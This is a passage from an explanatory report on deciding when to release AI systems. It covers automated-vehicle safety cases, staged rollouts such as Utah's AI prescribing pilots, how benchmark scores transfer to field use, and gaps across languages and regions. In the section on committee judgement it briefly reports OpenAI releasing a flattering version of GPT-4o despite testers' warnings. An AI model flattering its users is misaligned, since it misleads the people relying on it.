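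The rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. UN News reports that they must also fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety data.

The draft regulation, as quoted by Foretellix, does let assessors reject a manufacturer's safety case if the tests do not give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". The test scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. The manufacturer must explain how it selected them and the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The manufacturer therefore sets its own numerical targets, and the assessor judges whether they are reasonable.

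Carmakers and consumer advocates objected to this vagueness when the US regulator asked for comments on the draft global text in February 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, supported the text but complained that nobody had defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver" or how many scenarios were sufficient. It argued that manufacturers would face endless tests without these definitions. Consumer Reports (2026) also wanted objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver.

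They disagreed about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wanted an independent assessment, because otherwise the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. The Alliance replied, in effect, that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth, and that a review before release would delay cars that save lives. It also wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation. If the Alliance is right about capacity, a legal duty to submit a safety case will achieve little until governments hire people who can find the errors in one.

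Guidance on the rules may not resolve the disagreement. A passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another. According to the proposal, the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

### From shadow running to full release

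A safety case can support a small release before it can support a large one. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes five stages that a German research project used for four experimental vehicles. People first drove the vehicles by hand on test sites at no more than about 5 km/h, and then at higher speeds. The project then moved to automated driving with a safety driver, a rehearsal without guests, and finally the public demonstration. In May 2023 the vehicles drove themselves around a test track, three of them with passengers.

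Each stage had its own operating conditions and set of documents, which the team had agreed on early in development. If a document was missing, everyone could see which component was holding up the next stage. The developers of each component had to release it formally, an outside certification agency recommended for or against releasing the vehicle, and a committee decided. The same procedure would suit the emergency-call software, although a closed track is far simpler than a city.

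The first stage would be shadow running, in which software processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The city's call takers would work as before while the software transcribed every call in the background. Afterwards, the city would compare the addresses in the transcripts with the places where ambulances were needed. At 1,000 calls a day, this would yield 400 Spanish calls in one day, as many as the supplier tested in a whole slice, and 400 Vietnamese calls in eight days, whereas the supplier had found only 60 recordings. These calls would also have the accents, phone lines and background noise of real use.

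Shadow running can test claim B in the safety case but not claim C. Call takers never see the transcript, so the test can't show whether they would fail to correct it. Shadow running also has the same weakness as open-loop testing, because nobody reacts to what the software would have done.

A limited rollout fills this gap. The city could give the transcripts to one desk, perhaps with a second person listening to each call at first, and measure how many wrong addresses get past the call taker. It should set a rollback trigger beforehand, a result that would make it return to the old system. Suppose it withdraws the software as soon as it finds a twelfth wrong address in the first 1,000 calls. Software that exactly meets the 0.7% limit would average seven and reach twelve about 5% of the time. Software with a 2% rate would reach twelve 98% of the time, after about 600 calls on average.

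By then, twelve callers would have had an ambulance sent to the wrong place. Staging does not reduce that number, because detecting the fault takes as many errors at one desk as across the city, but it does limit the damage while people investigate. If the city needs a week to confirm where each ambulance should have gone, software with a 2% error rate adds seven wrong addresses at one desk, compared with 140 across all the desks.

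Some events should be enough to stop or restrict a release the first time they happen. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can block a release at Waymo or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened. Such a rule is useful only if the old system still works, so the city would have to make sure its call takers keep practicing taking addresses without a transcript.

A second city that buys the software cannot rely on the first city's decision alone. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, separates the approval of an automated vehicle from "deployment approval", which assesses the vehicle in the environment where it will operate. The second city could accept the supplier's evidence that the emergency-call software is secure and does not crash, but it would need its own evidence on languages, street names and phone lines, and on how its call takers use the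 transcript. A few days of shadow running could provide most of this. A similar local check would have helped the second hospital in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a staged release of an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not visited a doctor. The system chooses from a short list of topical drugs. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

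The state made this possible by waiving some of its rules for one product. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it, and the waiver covers only the service the company proposed. The agreement includes the company's safety protocol and states that the waiver is not an endorsement of the product.

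The first two stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The stages also need a limit on errors as well as a number of patients. Otherwise, the 101st patient would lose the advance check even if doctors had corrected half of the first 100 prescriptions.

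Utah had already tried a similar scheme for renewing existing prescriptions, with AI from the startup Doctronic. The scheme covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors check the first 250 renewals before patients receive them, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that this count restarts for each class of drug. Each class is therefore a separate slice, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets does not reduce the checks on psychiatric drugs.

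Nolla's pilot has a smaller first stage than Doctronic's, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. The likely defence is that an acne cream can do less harm than many of the 191 drugs. That is reasonable, but it illustrates how the size of a stage depends on an estimate of harm that the stage is too small to test.

### When judgement excuses a failed test

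The more evidence a committee may consider, the easier it is to find some that favours release. If the emergency-call software scores 91% in Spanish, a gate with a 93% floor blocks it. A committee might release it anyway because the simulated Spanish calls went well, call takers catch most errors and the release covers only one desk. Even if all of this were true, the committee would have let through the kind of failure the floor was meant to stop.

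OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o supports this objection. The company had a warning from expert testers but overruled it, so the additional evidence did not prevent the release.

Safety cases have a related weakness, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and may look for supporting evidence and leave out the rest. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk of confirmation bias. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who develop and run the tests. Another internal reviewer checks the writers' work for bias, but all of these people work for the company that wants to release the car.

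Supporters reply that fixed pass marks still depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the tests, thresholds and slices, often with less discussion than a safety board would give them. A committee that overrides a target it approved beforehand at least has to do so knowingly, and a written argument gives outsiders something to dispute. This reply is stronger when outsiders can see both the argument and the targets. Waymo's papers describe its process but do not compare its decisions with those that fixed pass marks would have produced, so they do not show which method makes fewer mistakes.

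A compromise is to let judgement block a release but not override a failed test. The city could treat 93% in each language as a minimum that no committee may waive, and let the committee reject software that passes but still worries its members. OpenAI's later commitment to let people's impressions block a launch goes part of the way towards this. The rule would sometimes delay good software that fell short by chance, but the supplier could retest it on new calls. It works less well where nobody can measure the important risk precisely, as with serious collisions, because a minimum would then block every release or none.

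### The risk to the first users

Staged release also exposes some people to the remaining faults. Callers to the first desk that uses the model have not agreed to take part in a trial, and neither has a pedestrian who crosses in front of a Waymo car. A cap on mileage limits how many people are harmed but does not make any single journey safer.

Doctors raised this objection to Utah's first pilot. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

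One answer is that every new system has first users, and a full release makes everyone a first user at once. Another is that the first stage can be the safest. A doctor approves each drug before Nolla's first 100 patients receive it, while the 600th patient may get no check at all. Most of the risk in such a scheme falls on people who arrive just after supervision loosens, so each step needs as much evidence as the first. A driverless car has no such protection once the operator leaves, so the tests with an operator on board matter a great deal.

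Delay can also harm people. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks the first pilot has meaningful safeguards and addresses real obstacles to care, such as a shortage of providers in rural areas. The pilot must also tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, so they can decline. The city cannot reasonably ask someone calling an ambulance to make that choice, but it could begin with a second listener on every call and compensate anyone harmed. In Utah, patients can still seek a legal remedy for physical harm under the laws that the state's agreement with Nolla does not waive.

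Good results from the first stage may not hold in the next. A city would probably choose its most experienced call takers for the first desk, and they would know that someone was checking their work. If they correct nine out of ten wrong addresses and the other desks correct eight, wrong addresses at the other desks will reach the dispatcher twice as often. The city can reduce this risk by choosing the second desk at random and keeping the same rollback trigger there.

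## Do test results carry over to real use?

A company that relies on a pass mark has to assume that a higher test score means better performance in use, whereas a city that releases software one desk at a time can observe that performance directly. Defenders of fixed pass marks think the assumption is usually true, so they see raising the score as the sensible way to improve the product. Critics think it holds only in some domains, and that developers have to show the link in each domain before a pass mark is informative there.

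The dispute mixes two questions. One is whether software that gets 94% of test calls right will also get about 94% of the city's calls right. The other is whether a version that beats the previous one on the test will also beat it in the city. A fixed minimum score of 93% is useful only if scores carry over. A release rule that compares each version with the last needs only the ranking to carry over, and the evidence that rankings do is considerably better than the evidence that scores do.

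### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and about the same period as the originals, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

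The models' ranking hardly changed between the two tests. A model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Models that scored 80% and 76% on the old test would score about 68.6% and 64.2% on the new one. An 80% pass mark on the old test would have selected the better of these two models, but that model would have been right only about 69% of the time on the new test.

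Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on their new photographs because those photographs were slightly harder than the originals. They found little sign that the drop came from developers tuning their models to the same test photographs for years. If it had, later models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained the least on the new photographs, but they gained slightly more. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores. Small decisions about which photographs to keep can therefore move a score by about eleven points, even when testers are trying to keep the test the same.

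Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's score on data like its training data against its score on data from a different source. They used a probit scale, which stretches both ends of the range so that a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%. For many shifts in the data, the points lay close to a straight line. When models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line explained 98% of the variation between models, even though the new test counted only each model's worst region.

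If such a line existed everywhere, a developer could measure a few models in the field, draw the line, and use it to convert any later model's test score into an expected field accuracy. Fixed pass marks would then work with only that conversion.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, the most serious in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals on which models look for breast cancer that has spread. Models that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (Teney et al., 2022) reports cases in Camelyon17 and four of five other collections where models with higher scores on familiar data did worse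 on unfamiliar data.

A linear trend across a whole test set can also hide such reversals within part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth, from a different hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar X-rays had a correlation of 0.86, which seems to support fixed marks, but on a subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total) the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

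Both figures can be true because accuracy on the remaining 23% varied much more between models. For example, if a one-point rise in the ordinary score went with a one-point fall on the 77% and a ten-point rise on the 23%, overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points.

The subset came from a computer search for images that break the pattern, and such a search will usually find some. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the images using some of their models and checked the correlation on others. The size of the subset also varied widely, down to 6% in a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. Still, the result is more worrying for a hospital than the failure of the pneumonia model that Saria and Subbaswamy describe. That model lost accuracy when it moved to other hospitals, which a local test would reveal. Here, a hospital could choose the model that scored better on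 a large test from another hospital and get the one that is worse for most patients.

### Measuring the loss from a real shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which the training data differ from the data met in use in ways that occur in practice. Five of its results follow, as accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Shift | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
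|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours on slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Spotting toxic comments | From all comments to the worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat | New places and seasons | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The measured effect of a shift depends on the comparison score, because a model may also score lower in a new setting if the cases there are harder. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to count even for a model trained there. Suppose the emergency-call software scores 96% on the supplier's calls and 88% on the city's. If similar software trained on the city's own calls would reach only 90%, then six of the eight points come from harder calls and two from the shift.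 All eight points affect callers, but retraining on local data would recover only two. For the wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second model on data that included the new setting and testing both models there. They did not do so for the tumour slides, so some of that 22.9-point gap may come from harder slides.

Training methods designed for such shifts rarely helped. On the toxic comments, one method raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56% to 70%, but on the tumour slides all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

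WILDS includes only datasets with large performance losses, so it cannot show how common such losses are. It leaves out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which models recognised objects from cars in different places. Defenders of fixed marks can fairly cite these shifts.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Models that meet a pass mark with the same score can still perform differently under other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image model on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9%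 on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on badly pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Google developed the model to help clinics that are short of doctors, and these clinics may well use cameras the model wasn't trained on. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study of Google's retinal screening in Thai clinics (Beede et al., 2020) on the need for such a model to handle images from different cameras and settings.

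These results are compatible with Miller's straight lines. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from very weak to very strong, and a line can fit such a range almost perfectly without helping anyone choose between two models half a point apart. Most release decisions are between models that close. Even in Recht's data, the model that came fourth on the old ImageNet test, only 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new one, and the old leader came third.

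Underspecification also affects companies that retrain often. When Uber retrains a model overnight with the same recipe, it gets a different model. The new model may handle unusual inputs differently even if its score on held-out data is unchanged, so the release gate would have to repeat the tests on unusual inputs each time.

### Evidence from language models

Developers often train language models further on particular kinds of task, which can also change how the models rank. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a baseline model with one specialised through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. The specialised model was clearly better on questions like those it had trained on, but its lead shrank as the questions became less similar, and it eventually scored below the baseline.

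One extra test on unfamiliar data may not be enough to catch this. Most studies of how language models handle such data use a single test set per task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared results on several sets, after subtracting the part of each result that the model's ordinary score could explain. It found no simple rule for when success on one unfamiliar set carries over to another, and recommends testing on several.

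Scores on public benchmarks help predict one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that the makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, reported 43 benchmark results, and investigates whether a few scores could predict the others. Prediction is easier when results exist for similar models and benchmarks. But if a few scores can predict the rest, 43 good scores are much weaker evidence than they appear to be, and none of them measures what happens to users.

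*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to deliver reliable benefits. One recurring mistake was to treat what people achieve with an AI's help as something they have learned to do. Documented cases are not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes a more hopeful approach, adjusting existing benchmarks until they predict which models people prefer. The adjusted benchmarks also worked for larger models that weren't used in the adjustment. People's preferences are an imperfect target, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed, but this approach at least tries to measure the link between test results and real use.

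### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

The best field evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals record what happened to each patient. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, also sells models that predict patient outcomes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares Epic's own figures with the combined results of outside studies. It uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not.

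| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies | Patients in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 542,983 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 922,754 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 145,595 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 217,885 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 93,863 |

The deterioration score's test results carried over almost exactly to real use, but the sepsis score's did not. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2021, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm setting the researchers examined, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs from different hospitals range from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model matched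 Epic's claim at some hospitals and did worse than guessing at others. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

One of the 2021 study's authors did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it considered more meaningful to doctors and patients. Epic's test may therefore have correctly measured how well the tool predicted the wrong outcome, and a larger sample of bills would not have revealed this.

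In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can train further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUCs in the four systems were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits.

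This success supports the critics as much as the defenders. Each health system ran a model trained on its own data, so it was Epic's training method that carried over. A shared alarm setting would not have, because catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a system in Georgia. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. The model also won't help with patients who become septic within an hour of arriving, before a blood count is available. The study left out these cases, which made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

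A silent trial elsewhere gave similar results. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version for almost six months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing its scores to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. The researchers detected no decline over time.

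Easy cases raised the overall AUC, though. Two-thirds of these visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. An equally good model could therefore score much lower at a hospital with a larger share of seriously ill patients.

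### Estimating accuracy before the answers are known

A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but the city has to pay someone to transcribe each call before it can check the software. Several methods estimate accuracy in use from unlabelled inputs alone, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing answers.

Importance weighting, which corrected for the share of Spanish calls in the city, works for any measurable difference in inputs. The estimate is

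estimated accuracy = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · cᵢ, with wᵢ = P_T(xᵢ) / P_S(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the software got test call i right and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is the weight of that call. In the city's case, weights of about 0.67 for English calls and 4 for Spanish ones gave 89.6% instead of 94.4%.

Uneven weights make the estimate less certain. The effective number of test calls is roughly the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 500 for a test of 1,000 calls. If only ten of the 1,000 had been in Spanish, each would have had a weight of 40, and the effective number would have been about 61. When test and field calls differ in ways that are harder to name than language, developers can train a second model to tell the two kinds of recording apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a test recording gets the weight p/(1 − p), where p is the model's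 estimate of the probability that the recording came from the field.

All of this assumes covariate shift, in which the right answer for each input stays the same. A similar method works for label shift. Suppose a sepsis model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest, and at a new hospital it flags 15% of all patients. If q is the share of patients with sepsis, then 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.15, so q is 10%, and 40% of the flagged patients have sepsis. But this works only if the model still flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest at the new hospital. If the new hospital has many cancer patients whose test results resemble sepsis, the model will flag more patients without sepsis, and the calculation will overestimate q.

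Other methods use the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy in the field. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, so its average confidence should be close to its accuracy. But a model that is calibrated in testing can be miscalibrated in the field. Two of D'Amour's retinal models were calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the fifth, so the clinic would have misjudged the accuracy of at least one of them by relying on its confidence.

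Developers can also train two models and count how often they disagree. At least one must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement, whatever the shift. A closer estimate requires assuming that errors grow in proportion to disagreements. D'Amour and colleagues published both figures for two groups of image models, which allows a rough check of this assumption. On the ordinary test, the first group had an error rate of 24% and its members disagreed on 16% of images. On ObjectNet, a test with everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Scaling up the error rate in proportion gives an estimate of 77%, and the actual rate was 74%. For the second, stronger group, the same calculation gives 55%, and the actual rate was 48%. These estimates are close enough to warn developers of a problem, but not accurate enough to determine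 whether a model meets a pass mark.

Two models trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) demonstrated a similar problem with a single model that read handwritten digits. They swapped the labels of 2 and 7 partway through, a simple concept shift. Accuracy fell from 86% to 70%, but a checker that monitored activity inside the model estimated it at 87% because the images had not changed.

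A second checker gave an estimate of 68%, because it also had rules for which digits belonged on which of three forms. It then triggered a request for people to label 500 images, and their labels gave an estimate of 71%. However, the rules detected the swap of 2 and 7 only because those digits belonged on different forms. They would have missed a swap of 1 and 7, which shared a form.

Label-free estimates are therefore better used as warnings than as evidence for a release. If the city transcribed 400 random calls, it would be able to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three points, without assuming anything about the type of shift.

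### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing forecasts of how their models will perform in real use before each release and scoring them afterwards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. A useful forecast would state where and when it applies, what is being measured, what counts as a correct answer, and a range for the result. About four in five results should fall within a developer's 80% ranges.

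Epic's second sepsis model shows what scoring would add. Epic reported results of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites but did not present them as a forecast. If it had, the range would have been right at one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, slightly too high at one, and too low at two. Hospitals would have been pleased with the model, but they would also have learned that results from three sites do little to predict the result at the next one.

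The scores should be compared with those of a simple forecast that performance in use will equal the test score. That forecast will be hard to beat if defenders of fixed marks are right. If critics are right, people who know the local patients, cameras or phone lines will beat it easily, and by a wider margin where conditions differ more from the test.

Even then, nobody could tell whether the pass mark separated good versions from bad, because companies release only the versions that pass and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. The city could find out by running a rejected version in shadow mode for just a week.

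## Do simulation and existing data miss regions, languages and conditions?

A week of shadow running would also include callers missing from every earlier test. Supporters of simulation think engineers can foresee most of these callers and simulate their calls before anyone depends on the software. Critics answer that engineers can simulate only the kinds of callers they think of, and that a supplier's recordings come from the places it already serves.

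### Why missing cases leave no estimate

Suppose a second city wants to buy the emergency-call software. Nine-tenths of its calls are in English and one-tenth are in Portuguese. The supplier has no Portuguese test calls to reweight, so importance weighting can't help, just as it couldn't with the first city's Vietnamese calls.

The supplier can still calculate limits. If the software gets 96% of English calls right, its overall accuracy is 86.4% if it gets every Portuguese call wrong and 96.4% if it gets every one right. To reach the 93% mark it would have to get 66% of the Portuguese calls right, and the supplier has no evidence either way. More generally, if a share u of real cases has no counterpart in the test, and accuracy on the rest is a, overall accuracy is between

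a(1 − u) and a(1 − u) + u.

The distance between the limits is u, here ten points, regardless of test size. Testing on held-out data does not detect the gap, because those data come from the same recordings as the training data.

The supplier could generate Portuguese calls with synthetic voices. Its engineers would choose what to vary, such as the voice, the background noise and the caller's distress, and everything else would stay fixed. If all the voices were Brazilian, the test would leave out callers from the Azores, whose Portuguese sounds quite different. Someone who knew the city might think of adding Azorean voices, but the synthesiser could produce them only if its makers had enough recordings of Azorean speakers. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, doesn't require engineers to choose what to vary, but the replays include only people who already use the product.

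### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no part of the vehicle has broken. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The areas are shown here with invented examples for the emergency-call software.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
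| Known to the developers | A siren drowns out the house number | Light traffic passes behind the caller |
| Unknown to the developers | Two people on one line give different addresses | A television is on, and the software ignores it |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or excluding the hazardous conditions. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for scenarios they have not met, and each one they find moves into the known area. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the vehicle on the road in case their risk estimate was wrong or conditions change.

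Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, think the unknown area can never be empty. An operational design domain can list lanes, signs, weather and kinds of road user, but not every colour, texture and combination of them. Data collected or generated to cover the domain may miss parts of it, and new parts also appear over time. When electric scooters arrived, many data sets had none, so a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. They therefore suggest recording in many real situations, which captures details that nobody specified and that a test track or synthetic data may leave out.

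An unfamiliar input does not always cause harm. In one example, a network's training data did not include a particular road sign that means stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops.

The division is not clear-cut, because engineers can know that a condition exists without knowing how their system behaves in it. They can also know about a condition in general but never have considered the particular version that causes problems.

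### Household objects in different countries

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial image-recognition systems on photographs of household items from homes around the world. Accuracy was about 15 to 20 percentage points lower on items from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on items from the United States, partly because items with the same name can look different or appear in different settings. Soap may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another, and a toothbrush may not be in a bathroom. The large photo collections used for training and testing came mostly from Europe and North America, so a test set drawn from them would contain few of the items that the systems got wrong.

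Rebuilding a test in the same way would not fill its geographic gaps. Recht and colleagues took the photographs for their second ImageNet test from the same website as the originals, so the new test probably had much the same gaps.

Larger models trained on more images may not fix this. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 100 models using two collections of household objects. Even for CLIP models, which learn from captioned images on the web, accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between regions. The gap was more than three times as wide for the best models as for the weakest. This does not mean that the newer models were worse for anyone, because a gap can widen while accuracy rises everywhere, for example from 60% and 55% in two regions to 90% and 75%. But a developer who looked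 only at the overall score would have overestimated the gain in the region that was already behind. Neither study is recent enough to cover the models of 2026.

### Accents and languages

Speech researchers measure transcripts by word error rate, which is

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound rather than from the speakers' choice of words.

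All of these speakers spoke English, so a purpose statement that listed only "English, Spanish, Vietnamese" would have put them in one slice, and a typical test set would have hidden the difference. If one speaker in 20 had been Black, the average error rate would have been 19.8%, less than a percentage point above the rate for white speakers. Companies have replaced the systems that Koenecke's team tested, so the two rates do not describe current software, but an average can still hide a group's higher error rate.

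Language models also do worse in languages with less training text. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 11,829 exam questions in each of 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3%. Imperfect translation might explain part of the gaps, but harder questions can't, because every language had the same ones.

Safety is harder to test across languages because the grader may have the same weaknesses as the model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with government bodies from countries including Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of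 harm, and so did the reliability of the language model that graded the answers, which the participants checked against human reviewers. A low count of unsafe answers in Telugu could therefore mean that the model was safe or that the grader missed unsafe answers, and someone who reads Telugu would have to check the answers to find out which.

These results make the critics' case about regions and languages fairly strong, because the models did worse on groups that were left out of the data. The best public evidence on conditions such as weather and roadworks comes from driving, and it is harder to interpret.

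### Waymo's recalls

Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, even when a software change can fix them. Waymo reported several between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Condition | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early | New software |
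| Floods (May 2026) | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but might not stop | No driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods |
| Freeway construction (June–July 2026) | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | New software and better handling of planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving |

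The school-bus fault came from a software change, not an unfamiliar object. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as an obstacle to the bus and moved the car on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Earlier releases were also designed to avoid holding up buses but did not have this effect.

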